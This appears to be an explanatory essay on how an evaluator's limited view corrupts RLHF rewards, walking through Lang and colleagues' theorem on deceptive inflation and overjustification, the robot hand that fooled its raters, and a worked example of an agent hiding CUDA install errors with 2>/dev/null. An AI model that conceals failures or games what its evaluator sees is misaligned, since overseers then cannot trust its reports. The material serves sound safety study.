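# Reward errors that arise when the evaluator sees only part of what happened

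## How an evaluator's limited view makes a reward wrong

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the reward, so developers base it on the judgement of an evaluator, which may be a person, another AI model or a program. The evaluator judges from what it observes, which can leave out much of what happened. The system may therefore earn a high reward for work it did badly or not at all.

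OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the standard example, a simulated robot hand trained to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched short videos of its attempts, two at a time, and said which attempt was better. In some videos the hand was between the camera and the ball, holding nothing, but it covered the ball just as a grasping hand would, so the evaluators took this for a grasp. The reward was based on their judgments, so the robot learned to put its hand there.

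The evaluators rightly wanted a grasp, but they rewarded something that only looked like one because the video didn't show depth. The developers dealt with the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that people could judge distance, which is consistent with this explanation. OpenAI's post describes the case in two sentences and an animation, without giving the number of evaluators who were fooled or how long they were fooled for, so it is good evidence that such an error can happen but not of how often it does.

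### The basic concepts

The state is a full description of the environment at one moment. For the robot hand, it includes the three-dimensional positions of the ball, the palm and every finger. A course of events is the sequence of states from the start of an attempt to its end. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, such as "if the ball is to the left, move left". In practice, a neural network computes the rule and may choose among several actions with different probabilities.

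The true reward is the value of what actually happened in each state. Suppose it is 1 for each step in which the fingers hold the ball and 0 otherwise. The true return, G, is the sum of these rewards over the whole attempt, so a robot that holds the ball for 30 steps out of 100 has G = 30 and one that hovers throughout has G = 0. Many treatments, including *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), allow for a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. J is a policy's average true return over all the courses of events it might produce, and the best policy has the highest J.

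Training usually has no access to the true reward, so it uses a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an example of a household robot and three rooms. Cleaning the attic has a true return of 1, and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen has a true return of 2. The proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other two rooms, so training on it favours cleaning the attic, which has the lower true return. Hand-written reward formulas often fail in this way. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe a robot whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block over instead of stacking it.

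To measure how far a proxy reward has moved a policy away from the intended behavior, experimenters need to know the true reward. A reward testbed is an experimental environment where the true reward is known. For example, experimenters can withhold a video game's score during training, then use it to evaluate the trained policy. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with seven Atari games and a set of simulated robots.

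Their paper set out the method behind the robot hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's choices replace the hand-written formula. The policy acts for a while, and the software picks out pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long. A person says which clip is better, or that the two are equally good, or that they cannot compare them, in which case the pair drops out of the data. A second neural network, the reward model, then assigns a reward to every step in such a way that the totals predict the choices. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to a and b, the model's probability that a person prefers the first clip is

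e^a / (e^a + e^b),

so totals of 2 and 1 give about 73%. The policy trains on these fitted rewards, produces new clips, and the cycle repeats. It is a very economical method. OpenAI's system learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through some 70 hours of simulated practice. But the economy also means that the reward model scores nearly everything the system does, and whatever the evaluators got wrong in their few hundred choices goes into all of those scores.

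The observation function, O, maps what happened to what the evaluator sees. For the robot hand, O mapped both a closed grip and a hovering hand to the same image from the one camera. An evaluator has a limited view if some different courses of events look the same to them, and a full view otherwise. Even a log of a million lines gives a limited view if it leaves out one error message that mattered. Lang and colleagues give the everyday example of ChatGPT reading web pages on a user's behalf. The user gives the answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without having seen the pages.

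When one observation could have come from several different events, the evaluator has to guess which one happened. Their belief, B, is the probability they give to each possibility. Suppose an ambiguous frame could show either a real grasp, worth 1, or a miss, worth 0. An evaluator who thinks a grasp is 90% likely will value the frame at 0.9, which is 0.9 too high if the hand was only hovering. One who thinks a grasp is 20% likely will value it at 0.2, which is 0.8 too low if the robot had the ball. An agent can therefore gain reward by looking better than it is when the evaluator is too trusting (deceptive inflation), or by giving up real value to prove what it did when the evaluator is too suspicious (overjustification).

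The evaluator sees the same image for two states, one worth 0 and the other worth 1. Whatever they believe about which state produced the image, they can give it only one value, so that value must be off by at least 0.5 for one of the states. A cleverer evaluator who sees only the same image can't avoid this error either.

### Four sources of error in a judged reward

A proxy based on an evaluator's judgements can go wrong in at least four ways. First, there may be too few labels. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training on Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. Second, the evaluator may misjudge what it can see. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how an authoritative tone or tidy formatting wins approval. Third,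 the system may interfere with the reward channel itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a board-game player that tampers with the sensor counting its score. Fourth, information about what happened may never reach the evaluator, as happened with the robot hand.

More feedback doesn't correct for a limited view if it comes through the same camera. It is better suited to a shortage of labels, and Krakovna and colleagues recommend it where a reward model generalises badly. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error in fitting their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but the errors of people watching a hovering hand mostly point the same way, so further comparisons would only reinforce the reward model's mistake. Lang and colleagues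 assume an infinite supply of comparisons in their analysis and still find a gap between the proxy and the true reward. Letting evaluators declare two clips incomparable offers little protection, since they will do so only if they notice that something is missing.

These errors are harder to distinguish from interference. Wang and colleagues sort failures by what the system exploits, and they put "camera-angle hacks" in the same class as rewritten tests and reward tampering because all of these work through the medium of oversight. That grouping is reasonable for identifying where an attack lands, but the failures differ in why the evaluator was wrong. The robot hand left the camera, the video and the scoring software unchanged, so better security around the reward code would not have helped, while a few white lines made a large difference.

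Some cases are on the border between a limited view and interference. Scott Emmons, a co-author of *When Your AIs Deceive You*, described one in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, in which a robot turns off the lights and then acts in the dark. This looks like interference because the robot has changed what the evaluator can see. In the formal treatment it still counts as a limited view, because the evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the environment, and a dark room is just another state where good and bad work look alike. Strictly speaking, interference begins when the system changes how a given state is turned into a score.

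### Not seeing and not understanding

An evaluator who sees everything can still misjudge it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) distinguishes lacking access to a course of events from lacking the competence to judge it. Its example of lacking competence is an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, which an evaluator can read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct. Such errors come from misjudging what is visible rather than from a limited view, and they can be severe. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checked summaries written by a language model and missed over half of the critical errors, despite having unlimited time.

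The mathematics does not require us to distinguish a limited view from poor interpretation. As Emmons told Filan, the word "belief" covers both how much evidence the observations carry and how well the evaluator interprets it, so a wrong belief can come from either. The remedies are different, though. Even a perfect reasoner can't give good feedback on what a robot does inside a closed room without a camera there, while a layman who has a full proof but can't follow it needs a mathematician. In principle, one can find out which problem an evaluator has by showing them everything that happened, giving them time to take it in, and asking for a new judgment. If the new judgment is correct, the limited view caused the error.

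Limited time can act like a limited view or like limited skill. An evaluator with five minutes and a log of several thousand lines will read a few screens of it, and the unread lines will affect the verdict no more than if nobody had recorded them. Casper and colleagues call this "effective partial observability". An evaluator with five minutes and a two-page proof may read every word but have no time to check a single step, in which case haste has the same effect as incompetence. Many real evaluations probably involve some of both, and *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does not separate them. Its evaluator lacks the time and the capacity to assess everything an agent did, and so judges from a partial observation.

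Emmons would extend the idea to treat weak reasoning as a kind of not seeing. If a chess program can search ten times as many positions as its human opponent, one can say that it sees the values of positions the human never reached. He added that his paper contains nothing precise about this, and there is some reason for caution, because the human in that example can see the whole board. Calling the unsearched positions hidden makes the model more general, but it also makes it harder to tell whether to give the evaluator more information or more help with the information they have.

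That question affects how hopeful one should be. Casper and colleagues class partial observability as a tractable problem that better practice within RLHF could address, but they class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental limit of the method. The robot hand example supports their view of partial observability. I would be cautious about applying it to software agents that work for hours in the background, because a full view of their work often takes too much effort to get. Lang and colleagues expect that, by default, evaluators of such systems will not observe everything that matters.

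### The evaluator's view and the policy's view

In its older and more common use, "partially observable" means that the policy lacks information. For example, a card player cannot see the other hands, and a delivery robot knows only the corridor in front of it. Ordinary research on partially observable environments studies how to act well under such conditions and takes the reward as given. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that most reinforcement learning systems of the time assumed that the agent experiences its reward directly, even where it perceives other parts of the environment incompletely.

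Lang and colleagues instead give the policy access to the full state and restrict only the evaluator to observations. Li and colleagues use the same arrangement and call it "evaluation-side partial observability". Limiting the policy's view produces different symptoms from limiting the evaluator's. If the policy cannot see the ball, it will miss it, and a correct reward will reflect the miss, so anyone who follows the score can tell that something is wrong. If the evaluator cannot see the ball, the score can still go up while the ball stays on the table, even though the policy may have the ball's exact position.

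The evaluator and the policy can both have limited views. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and therefore closes its eyes. The robot's own camera supplies the evidence for the reward, so closing its eyes blinds both the policy and the evaluator. Emmons has considered studying the general case, in which the human and the robot each miss something, in later work. Filan suggested to him that the results would probably carry over if the robot merely had a more detailed view than the human, but neither offered a proof.

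The original papers use the word "observation" differently. Christiano and colleagues use it for what the environment sends to the policy, while the human gets a video clip. In Lang and colleagues' paper, it means what the human gets. An environment that its makers describe as partially observable may therefore still give its evaluator a full view.

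## The theorem on deceptive inflation and overjustification

The robot hand is a single case, but Lang and colleagues proved a general result in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. If training under a limited view settles on a policy that is worse than the best one available, then, leaving ties aside, the evaluator must overrate that policy more than the best one, or underrate it less while its true performance is lower, or both. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but it rests on a model of how evaluators choose and how the software learns from their choices.

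### From comparisons to the observed return

Take an evaluator with a full view who compares two courses of events, s and s′. The model gives the probability that they prefer s as

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β × (G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, and the positive number β measures how consistent the evaluator is. With β = 1, this is the rule RLHF uses to fit its reward model, and the evaluator chooses the higher-valued option 73% of the time when the values differ by 1. With β = 3, the figure rises to 95%. Such an evaluator, called Boltzmann-rational, makes fewer mistakes as the difference in value grows.

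We can also use this rule to calculate differences in return from the evaluator's choices. If β = 1 and the evaluator picks s in 88% of comparisons, the difference in returns is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. With unlimited comparisons, we can calculate the difference between any two returns, and therefore the whole return function up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, because it changes every policy's average return by the same amount. So when the evaluator sees everything that happened, the comparisons are enough to identify the best policy, a result that Lang and colleagues take from earlier work by Skalse and others.

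Now suppose the evaluator sees only the observations O(s). They know that they are missing something, and they still care about what actually happened. They therefore value an observation o at the return they expect, given their belief:

G_O(o) = the sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s).

Evaluators then compare observations by the same rule as before. With β = 1, the trusting evaluator who values the ambiguous clip of the robot hand at 0.9 prefers it to an obvious miss 71% of the time, whether or not the hand was holding the ball.

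Standard RLHF takes no account of any of this. The software assumes that the evaluator saw the courses of events themselves, and it looks for a return function that would explain their choices. Inverting the sigmoid then gives, again up to a constant,

G_obs(s) = G_O(O(s)).

This is the observed return, G_obs, the return the evaluator expects after seeing what s looked like. Training on it maximises J_obs, the policy's average observed return. More comparisons make the estimate of G_obs more precise but don't bring G_obs closer to G.

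In a post about the paper, Lang and colleagues rearrange the sum to compare J_obs with J. J weights the value of each course of events by how often the policy produces it, whereas J_obs weights the same value by how strongly the evaluator believes, on average, that those events took place. The policy therefore earns reward for making the evaluator believe that something good happened.

The derivation lets the software assign any value to a whole trajectory, whereas the reward model of Christiano and colleagues adds up the rewards for each step. G_obs may not be such a sum, since an error message in the last frame can change what the evaluator believes about all the earlier ones. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but set it aside for convenience, believing it doesn't change the basic picture. It could matter in some cases, though. For example, Emmons told Filan that a system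 which worked out a reward for each state might discover what the evaluator liked about a trajectory and then pursue that without the wasteful display. For reward models that add up steps, J_obs is best treated as an approximation of what training maximises.

### Two errors and four behaviours

The evaluator can be wrong in either direction, and Lang and colleagues measure the two directions separately:

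E+(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E−(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

E+ is the overestimation error and E− is the underestimation error. At least one of them is zero for any single course of events, but both can have a positive average under a policy that produces many. Suppose the robot grasps the ball in half its attempts and hovers in the other half, and the evaluator rates every attempt at 0.9. This overrates each hovering attempt by 0.9 and underrates each grasp by 0.1, so average E+ is 0.45 and average E− is 0.05.

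A change in policy can raise or lower either average, so there are four possible behaviours. Emmons illustrated two of them for Filan with an example from his childhood, when his parents told him to clean the house and he wanted to go out and play. The table adds examples of the other two.

| Change in the average error | Effect on the parents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E+ rises | They overrate the work more | The child sweeps dirt under the couch |
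| E+ falls | They overrate the work less | The child points out a corner he missed |
| E− rises | They underrate the work more | The child shuts the door of a room he has cleaned, and they assume it is dirty |
| E− falls | They underrate the work less | The child carries the broom through the living room |

"Rises" and "falls" need something to compare with. Lang and colleagues use a reference policy, which stands for what the system would have done without some intervention. Here the intervention is the limited view, so the reference is the policy with the highest true return. Writing π for the trained policy and π_ref for the reference, the two definitions are:

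- Deceptive inflation: average E+ is higher under π than under π_ref, and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
- Overjustification: average E− is lower under π than under π_ref, and J(π) < J(π_ref).

Unlike deceptive inflation, a fall in underestimation leaves the evaluator better informed, but it can still do harm if informing the evaluator takes time away from the task. Lang and colleagues give the example of a student and an adviser. Suppose the student could do five days of research a week, but the adviser sees little of it and credits only two. If the student instead spends two days writing a report, the adviser correctly credits the remaining three. Underestimation falls from three days to none and the observed return rises from two to three, but the research actually done falls from five days to three. The definition's second condition, that J must fall, accounts for this loss. A report that took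 no time would lower E− without lowering J, so it would not count as overjustification.

The term "overjustification" comes from psychology, where it describes people losing their own motivation for a task once someone starts paying them to do it. The resemblance is loose, and Filan suggested a closer parallel in costly signalling, the economists' term for giving something up to prove a quality that one really has. Emmons agreed that the two sound similar but noted that a job applicant who signals bears the loss themselves, whereas an overjustifying system gets a higher reward and the human bears the loss.

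### The theorem and its proof

Let π_obs be a policy that maximises J_obs and π_true a policy that maximises J. Assume that the evaluator's observations are deterministic, so a given state always looks the same, that π_obs does not maximise J, and that π_true does not maximise J_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that, relative to π_true, π_obs then exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

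The proof starts from a single course of events. If G_obs(s) is above G(s), then E+(s) is the difference and E−(s) is zero. If it is below, E+(s) is zero and E−(s) is the size of the difference. If the two returns are equal, both errors are zero. In every case

E+(s) − E−(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s).

Averaging both sides over the courses of events that a policy π produces gives

average E+(π) − average E−(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

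The mixed robot policy above can serve as a check. On average, its attempts look worth 0.9 but are worth 0.5. The difference is 0.4, which equals 0.45 − 0.05.

Next, compare the two policies. Since π_obs maximises J_obs and π_true does not, J_obs(π_obs) > J_obs(π_true). Since π_true maximises J and π_obs does not, J(π_obs) < J(π_true). The quantity J_obs − J is therefore larger for π_obs than for π_true. By the identity, average E+ minus average E− must be larger too, and rearranging the terms gives

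[average E+(π_obs) − average E+(π_true)] + [average E−(π_true) − average E−(π_obs)] > 0.

The rise in overestimation and the fall in underestimation have a positive sum, so at least one of them must be positive. If overestimation has risen, the policy exhibits deceptive inflation, because its observed return has also risen. If underestimation has fallen, the policy exhibits overjustification, because its true return has also fallen.

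The condition on π_true excludes ties, and the theorem can fail without it. Suppose the evaluator is certain that the ambiguous image shows a grasp. Grasping and hovering then both look worth 1, so both maximise J_obs, and training may produce hovering. Average overestimation rises from 0 to 1, but the observed return doesn't rise, so this isn't deceptive inflation as defined. Underestimation is zero under both policies, so it isn't overjustification either. The paper's appendix restates the theorem without the condition, and the proof there has one inequality backwards, putting the best policy's true return below that of π_obs. With the condition added and the inequality reversed, the proof works.

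The algebra also shows that the rise in overestimation plus the fall in underestimation equals the gain in observed return plus the loss in true return. For the student, underestimation falls by three days, which is the one day gained in the adviser's estimate plus the two days of research lost.

An example in the paper's appendix shows that both failures can arise from pure luck. An episode starts in state a, b or c, and the evaluator cannot tell a from b. From a, the policy can go to c either directly or through b. From b, every episode goes to c and stays there. Suppose c has reward 0, and an evaluator who sees one ambiguous state followed by c thinks the episode is equally likely to have started in a or b.

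The policy does not control where it starts. First let a be a bad start, worth −10, and b be worth 1. Going through b gives a true return of −9, and the evaluator can work out what happened because two ambiguous states in a row can only mean a and then b. Going straight to c gives −10, but the evaluator thinks the policy may have started in b and values this path at −4.5. Training on the observed return therefore makes the policy go straight to c, which hides the bad start. Now let a be worth 10 and b be worth −1. Going straight to c gives 10, but the evaluator values it at 4.5, while the detour through b gives 9 and is valued at 9. Training now makes the policy take the detour, which reveals the good start but lowers the true return by 1.

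### What depends on each assumption

The final algebra applies to any two policies where one has the higher observed return and the other the higher true return, and the appendix proves it as a lemma in that form. The theorem's assumptions are mostly needed to show that RLHF maximises J_obs. When Filan asked whether the trade-off was specific to RLHF, Emmons thought the mathematics probably did not depend on it but wanted to check, and the lemma confirms that it does not. A manager who chooses between two contractors by their progress reports faces the same trade-off.

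The theorem assumes deterministic observations, which means that a given state always looks the same to the evaluator. Different states may still look alike. If the evaluator instead sees a random sample of log lines, the same course of events can look good one day and bad the next, and inverting the sigmoid no longer yields the average observed return. Suppose that, with β = 1, a course of events looks worth 4 half the time and 0 the other half, and the evaluator compares it with one that always looks worth 0. The evaluator prefers the first in about 74% of comparisons, from which the software infers a difference of about 1.05, although the average observed difference is 2. The identity still holds for the averaged returns, but training is no longer guaranteed to pick the policy that maximises J_obs.

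**Boltzmann-rational comparisons** let the software recover how much better one option looks to the evaluator, as well as which looks better. Emmons told Filan that the Boltzmann rule describes noise in the evaluator's answers, while the belief describes which facts the evaluator takes into account. Filan found it strange to infer exact strengths of preference from error rates but concluded that the assumption was generous to RLHF, and Emmons agreed. Lang and colleagues also call the assumption false in practice but optimistic, and they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

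They support this with an example in which training fails however the evaluator chooses. The system's actions a, b and c lead to states of the same names, except that c sometimes leads to state a. The best action is c, but states b and c look the same to the evaluator. If the learned reward is higher for their shared image than for state a, the system learns to choose b, because b always produces that image. If it is lower, the system learns to choose a. It does not learn to choose c in either case. Replying to a reader of the post by Lang and colleagues, Lang agreed that the Boltzmann rule only serves to extract the observed return from the evaluator's choices, and that knowing the observed return exactly would not solve the problem.

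Lang and colleagues assume that the policy sees the full state, which allows the learned return to depend on details that the evaluator cannot see. The lemma doesn't require this assumption. If the policy also has a limited view, the same inequalities hold when the reference is the best policy available to a system with that view. The earlier step would need a new argument, because a reward model that also sees only part of the state may be unable to represent G_obs.

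The model assumes that observations depend only on the state, which leaves out systems that report on their own work. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing. One could extend the model by counting each message as part of the state, like a line in a log file. But the evaluator's belief would then have to include how much to trust the messages, which the paper does not examine.

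The belief can come from any source, whether careful reasoning or prejudice, as long as its probabilities for each observation add up to 1. But it must not depend on which policy is being evaluated, because an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would make no error on average.

Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a related method, inverse preference learning. DPO is a popular alternative to RLHF that adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This doesn't help, because DPO relies on the same comparison rule and still treats each choice as a judgement of what happened. The observed return therefore enters through the policy's own probabilities.

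DPO and most RLHF on language models also penalise the policy for moving too far from the model that training started with, which weakens the conclusion slightly. Suppose one policy maximises J_obs minus the penalty and another maximises J minus the same penalty. Adding the two optimality conditions cancels the penalties, so J_obs − J is still at least as high for the policy trained on appearances. If it is strictly higher, overestimation must have risen or underestimation must have fallen. But because the two policies may incur different penalties, it no longer follows that the observed return rose or that the true return fell. Each definition also requires one of those changes.

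### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not imply that RLHF produces policies that look better than they are, and Example D.7 in the paper's appendix shows why. The system chooses among four actions, a to d, which normally lead to states of the same names. States a and b look alike, as do c and d, and the evaluator considers the two states in each pair equally likely. In each case one action sometimes leads to a different state. Lang and colleagues give only the order of the values, so the numbers below are one possible choice.

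| Values of a, b, c, d | Slip | Action chosen by J_obs | True return | Observed return | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −100, 6, 4 | d ends in b, 5% | c | 6 | 5 | a |
| 8, −100, 6, 10 | d ends in b, 5% | c | 6 | 8 | a |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | a ends in d, 50% | b | 6 | 8 | b |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | b ends in d, 50% | a | 10 | 8 | a |

With the values 10, −100, 6 and 4, training produces a suboptimal policy that looks worse than it is. Action a is the best, but it looks the same as the disastrous b, so the evaluator values both at −45. The trained policy therefore chooses c, which is worth 6 and looks worth 5. Relative to a, underestimation falls from 55 to 1 and the true return falls from 10 to 6, so this is overjustification.

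When a is worth 8 and d is worth 10, training picks c for the same reason as before: the other image might come from b. This time the evaluator overrates c by 2, because d, which shares its image, is now worth more than c. Relative to a, the policy shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Whether the chosen policy looks better than it is depends on what else shares its image, and training on J_obs doesn't reward the mismatch itself.

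When a slips into d half the time, b is the best available action, and maximizing J_obs also selects it. The evaluator still values b at 8 when it is worth 6, because they cannot rule out a. The definition doesn't count this as deceptive inflation, because the reference policy causes the same overestimate. So to determine whether the limited view made training go wrong, we need to know how much the evaluator would overrate the best policy, as well as how much they overrate the trained system.

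The theorem concerns averages, so π_obs may produce some flattering sequences of events less often than π_true does, as long as the net change is in the other direction. It also doesn't determine which failure will occur. Filan said that if he thought the robot had an 80% chance of being deceptive, it would overjustify, and if he thought the chance was 1%, it really would deceive him. On his reading, overjustification is a drawback of our caution. Emmons accepted this and declined to call overjustification a new danger. He also saw something hopeful in it, because the pressure to look good gives the system a reason to inform people about whatever it does well.

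The result also describes the end point of training, and Emmons said that he and his co-authors had not analyzed how a system would reach it. A real system stops short of the maximum and learns from limited data. The lemma still applies to such a system if its observed return is higher than the best policy's and its true return is lower, but nobody has proved that real training produces this outcome.

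Lang and colleagues consider a common case in which answers are either right or wrong and an evaluator approves or rejects each one. The average errors are then quantities that experimenters already measure. Average E+ is the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, and average E− is the share that are right but rejected. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the evaluator approves 54 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Average E+ is 0.10, and the false positive rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Average E− is 0.06, and the false negative rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. If training raises the number of approved answers from 64 to 74 while the number of right answers stays at 60, the false positive rate must go up, the false negative rate must go down, or both.

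### Whether "deceptive" is the right word

Lang and colleagues call the system's behaviour deceptive under a definition by Park and others, which requires the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. In the theorem, a rise in average overestimation represents the systematic false beliefs, and a rise in observed return represents what the system pursues instead of the truth. The system can meet this definition without having beliefs about the evaluator or wanting to mislead anyone.

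Their main defence is that the result is the same for the person deceived. In their post, Lang and colleagues place the behaviour at level 3 or higher on a scale of animal deception. At level 3, an animal has learned a misleading behaviour because it paid off. They cannot rule out that RLHF also produces level 4, where the deceiver takes account of what its victim believes. Emmons told Filan that they deliberately avoided referring to the system's internal processes. He thinks the definition fits ordinary usage best when the policy is produced by an optimisation process. Opening the refrigerator door would seem innocent if it just happened to convince someone that the robot had cleaned the house, but it is different if the robot learned to open the door because doing so earned it a thumbs-up.

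Ward and colleagues, whose work Lang and colleagues cite, did include intention in their 2023 formal definition of deception. Deceptive inflation does not require intention, so researchers can check for it from a policy's behaviour and the evaluator's beliefs without first agreeing on what it means for a neural network to intend something. But a finding of deceptive inflation is not evidence that a system is planning against its overseers, and anyone who cites the theorem as such evidence is using the ordinary meaning of "deceptive" rather than the paper's.

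Filan objected more to the comparison than to the missing intention. He noted that whether a policy counts as deceptive depends on how badly the human forms beliefs, even if the robot does the same thing, and that a policy could cause many false beliefs without counting as deceptive, as long as the best policy caused more. Conversely, the best policy might give people a lot of hard-to-convey information as a by-product of doing the task well. A policy that gave them less might then count as deceptive even though it hid nothing.

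Emmons and his co-authors had worried about similar cases. In one thought experiment, they asked whether a robot that does nothing deceives its owner about the names in a phone book, given that it could have read them aloud. If only errors about the return count, the robot isn't deceptive, because the owner doesn't care about the names. This doesn't fully answer Filan's objection about the highly informative best policy, because such a policy may well inform people about things they do care about. Emmons replied that one could choose a more modest reference policy. He and his co-authors had considered a definition that left the choice open, but they dropped it because changing the reference can change the definition's meaning so much that the definition would be easy to misuse.

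The theorem can also fail with a different reference policy, as Emmons acknowledged. Suppose the reference policy does nothing and has true and observed returns of 0, while the trained policy has true and observed returns of 5, where a true return of 6 was possible. The trained policy is suboptimal, but neither definition applies, because the evaluator judges its return correctly and both its returns are higher than the reference policy's.

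## A worked example with an agent that installs software

The theorem does not determine whether a limited view leads to deceptive inflation or overjustification. In Lang and colleagues' main example, the outcome depends on how likely the agent's task is to succeed and how suspicious the evaluator is. The example is small enough to work out by hand.

A user wants an agent to install Nvidia's driver, which lets the computer use its graphics card, and CUDA, which runs general calculations on that card. CUDA needs the driver, so installing CUDA first always fails. The agent types commands, and the evaluator sees only a log file of the messages they print.

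Once the driver is installed, the agent can stop, install CUDA in the ordinary way, or install it with `2>/dev/null` added to the command. With an ordinary installation, the log shows either a success or an error. Programs on Unix-like systems print error messages to a separate stream, and `2>/dev/null` discards that stream. A successful installation then still prints its usual message, but a failed one prints nothing.

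Installing the driver has a reward of 1, and installing CUDA successfully has a reward of 10. A visible failure has a reward of −5, and a hidden failure has a reward of −5 − r, where r measures how much the evaluator minds the concealment. Rewards are not discounted, so installing the driver and then CUDA successfully gives G = 11, while installing the driver and then failing visibly gives G = −4.

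The example also needs two probabilities. The first, p, is the chance that CUDA installs once the driver is there, and it is the same whether or not the agent suppresses errors. The second, h, is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log confirms that the driver installed but contains nothing about CUDA. The evaluator assigns the remaining 1 − h to the agent having stopped.

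### When hiding errors pays

Let p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5. If a log confirms that the driver was installed and then shows nothing more, the evaluator thinks it is equally likely to come from a job worth 1 or a job worth −5, and so values it at −2. The table gives the figures for every possible sequence of events.

| What happened | What the log shows | G | G_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
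| Driver, then CUDA succeeds | Both successes | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver, then the agent stops | Driver only | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Driver, then CUDA fails and the error is hidden | Driver only | −5 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| Driver, then CUDA fails visibly | Driver and an error | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent stops at once | Nothing | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| CUDA fails without the driver and the error is hidden | Nothing | −6 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
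| CUDA fails visibly without the driver | An error | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The first row covers two sequences of events, because CUDA can succeed with or without `2>/dev/null`. The evaluator can't tell these apart either, but both are worth 11, so this causes no error. The fifth and sixth rows use the same level of suspicion for an entirely empty log. Lang and colleagues assume this to keep the algebra short. Policies that skip the driver never score highest on either measure, so only the three options above remain.

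If the agent installs CUDA openly, it gets 11 half the time and −4 half the time, so J = 3.5. The evaluator judges both outcomes correctly, so J_obs is also 3.5. If the agent hides errors, it gets 11 or −5, so J = 3. But the evaluator values the hidden failure at −2, so J_obs = 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Stopping after the driver has J = 1 and J_obs = −2. Installing CUDA openly is therefore the best policy, but training on the observed return selects the policy that hides errors.

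This is deceptive inflation because the trained policy has both a higher average overestimation E+ than the best policy (1.5 versus 0) and a higher observed return (by 1). The increase of 1.5 in overestimation equals the gain of 1 in observed return plus the loss of 0.5 in true return, as it must by the proof of the theorem.

The evaluator in this case thinks there is an even chance that the agent hid an error, so they are not especially gullible. They still prefer the silent log because it might mean that the agent stopped with a working driver and no failed installation, which a visible error rules out. If their choices follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, they pick the silent log over the visible failure in 88% of comparisons.

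To find the level of suspicion at which hiding stops paying, compare the two ways a failure can look. The silent log has an observed return of

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r),

and a visible failure has an observed return of −4. Hiding pays if the first number is larger, which means that

h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1 the switching point is 5/6, so the evaluator must be more than 83% sure that the installation failed when the log is silent before training favours open installation. The chance of success, p, doesn't appear in the formula because open and hidden installation succeed equally often and look the same when they do, so only their failures affect the comparison.

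A larger penalty lowers the switching point, to 50% if r = 5 and to 10% if r = 45. But an evaluator who is only 1% suspicious would need a penalty of more than 495, about fifty times what CUDA is worth. The penalty has little effect when suspicion is low because the evaluator can't tell which silent logs hide a failure, so they can't apply the full penalty to those logs alone. Instead, they mark down every silent log by h(5 + r), including the logs of agents that simply stopped and had nothing to hide.

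The true loss here is small and comes entirely from the penalty. Both policies install CUDA equally often, so their true returns differ by (1 − p)r, which is 0.5 in this example. If r = 0, concealment carries no penalty and the two policies are equally good. Hiding errors still raises the observed return from 3.5 to 4.75 and average overestimation from 0 to 1.25, so it meets the definition of deceptive inflation without lowering the true return. The false belief may still do harm after the episode, because a user who thinks that nobody has tried to install CUDA may waste an afternoon on an installation that has already failed. The model can represent that harm only through r, so how bad the deception is in the model depends on the value its designers chose for r.

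The result also depends on the evaluator not knowing the policy. An evaluator who knew that this agent always suppressed errors would read every silent log as a hidden failure, value it at −5, and give the policy its true value of 3. That evaluator would then rate open installation higher, at 3.5.

### When stopping looks like concealment

A CUDA attempt adds 10 with probability p and subtracts 5 otherwise, so it is worth making only if 10p − 5(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/3. Suppose the graphics card is old and p = 0.1. The best policy is then to install the driver and stop, which has J = 1.

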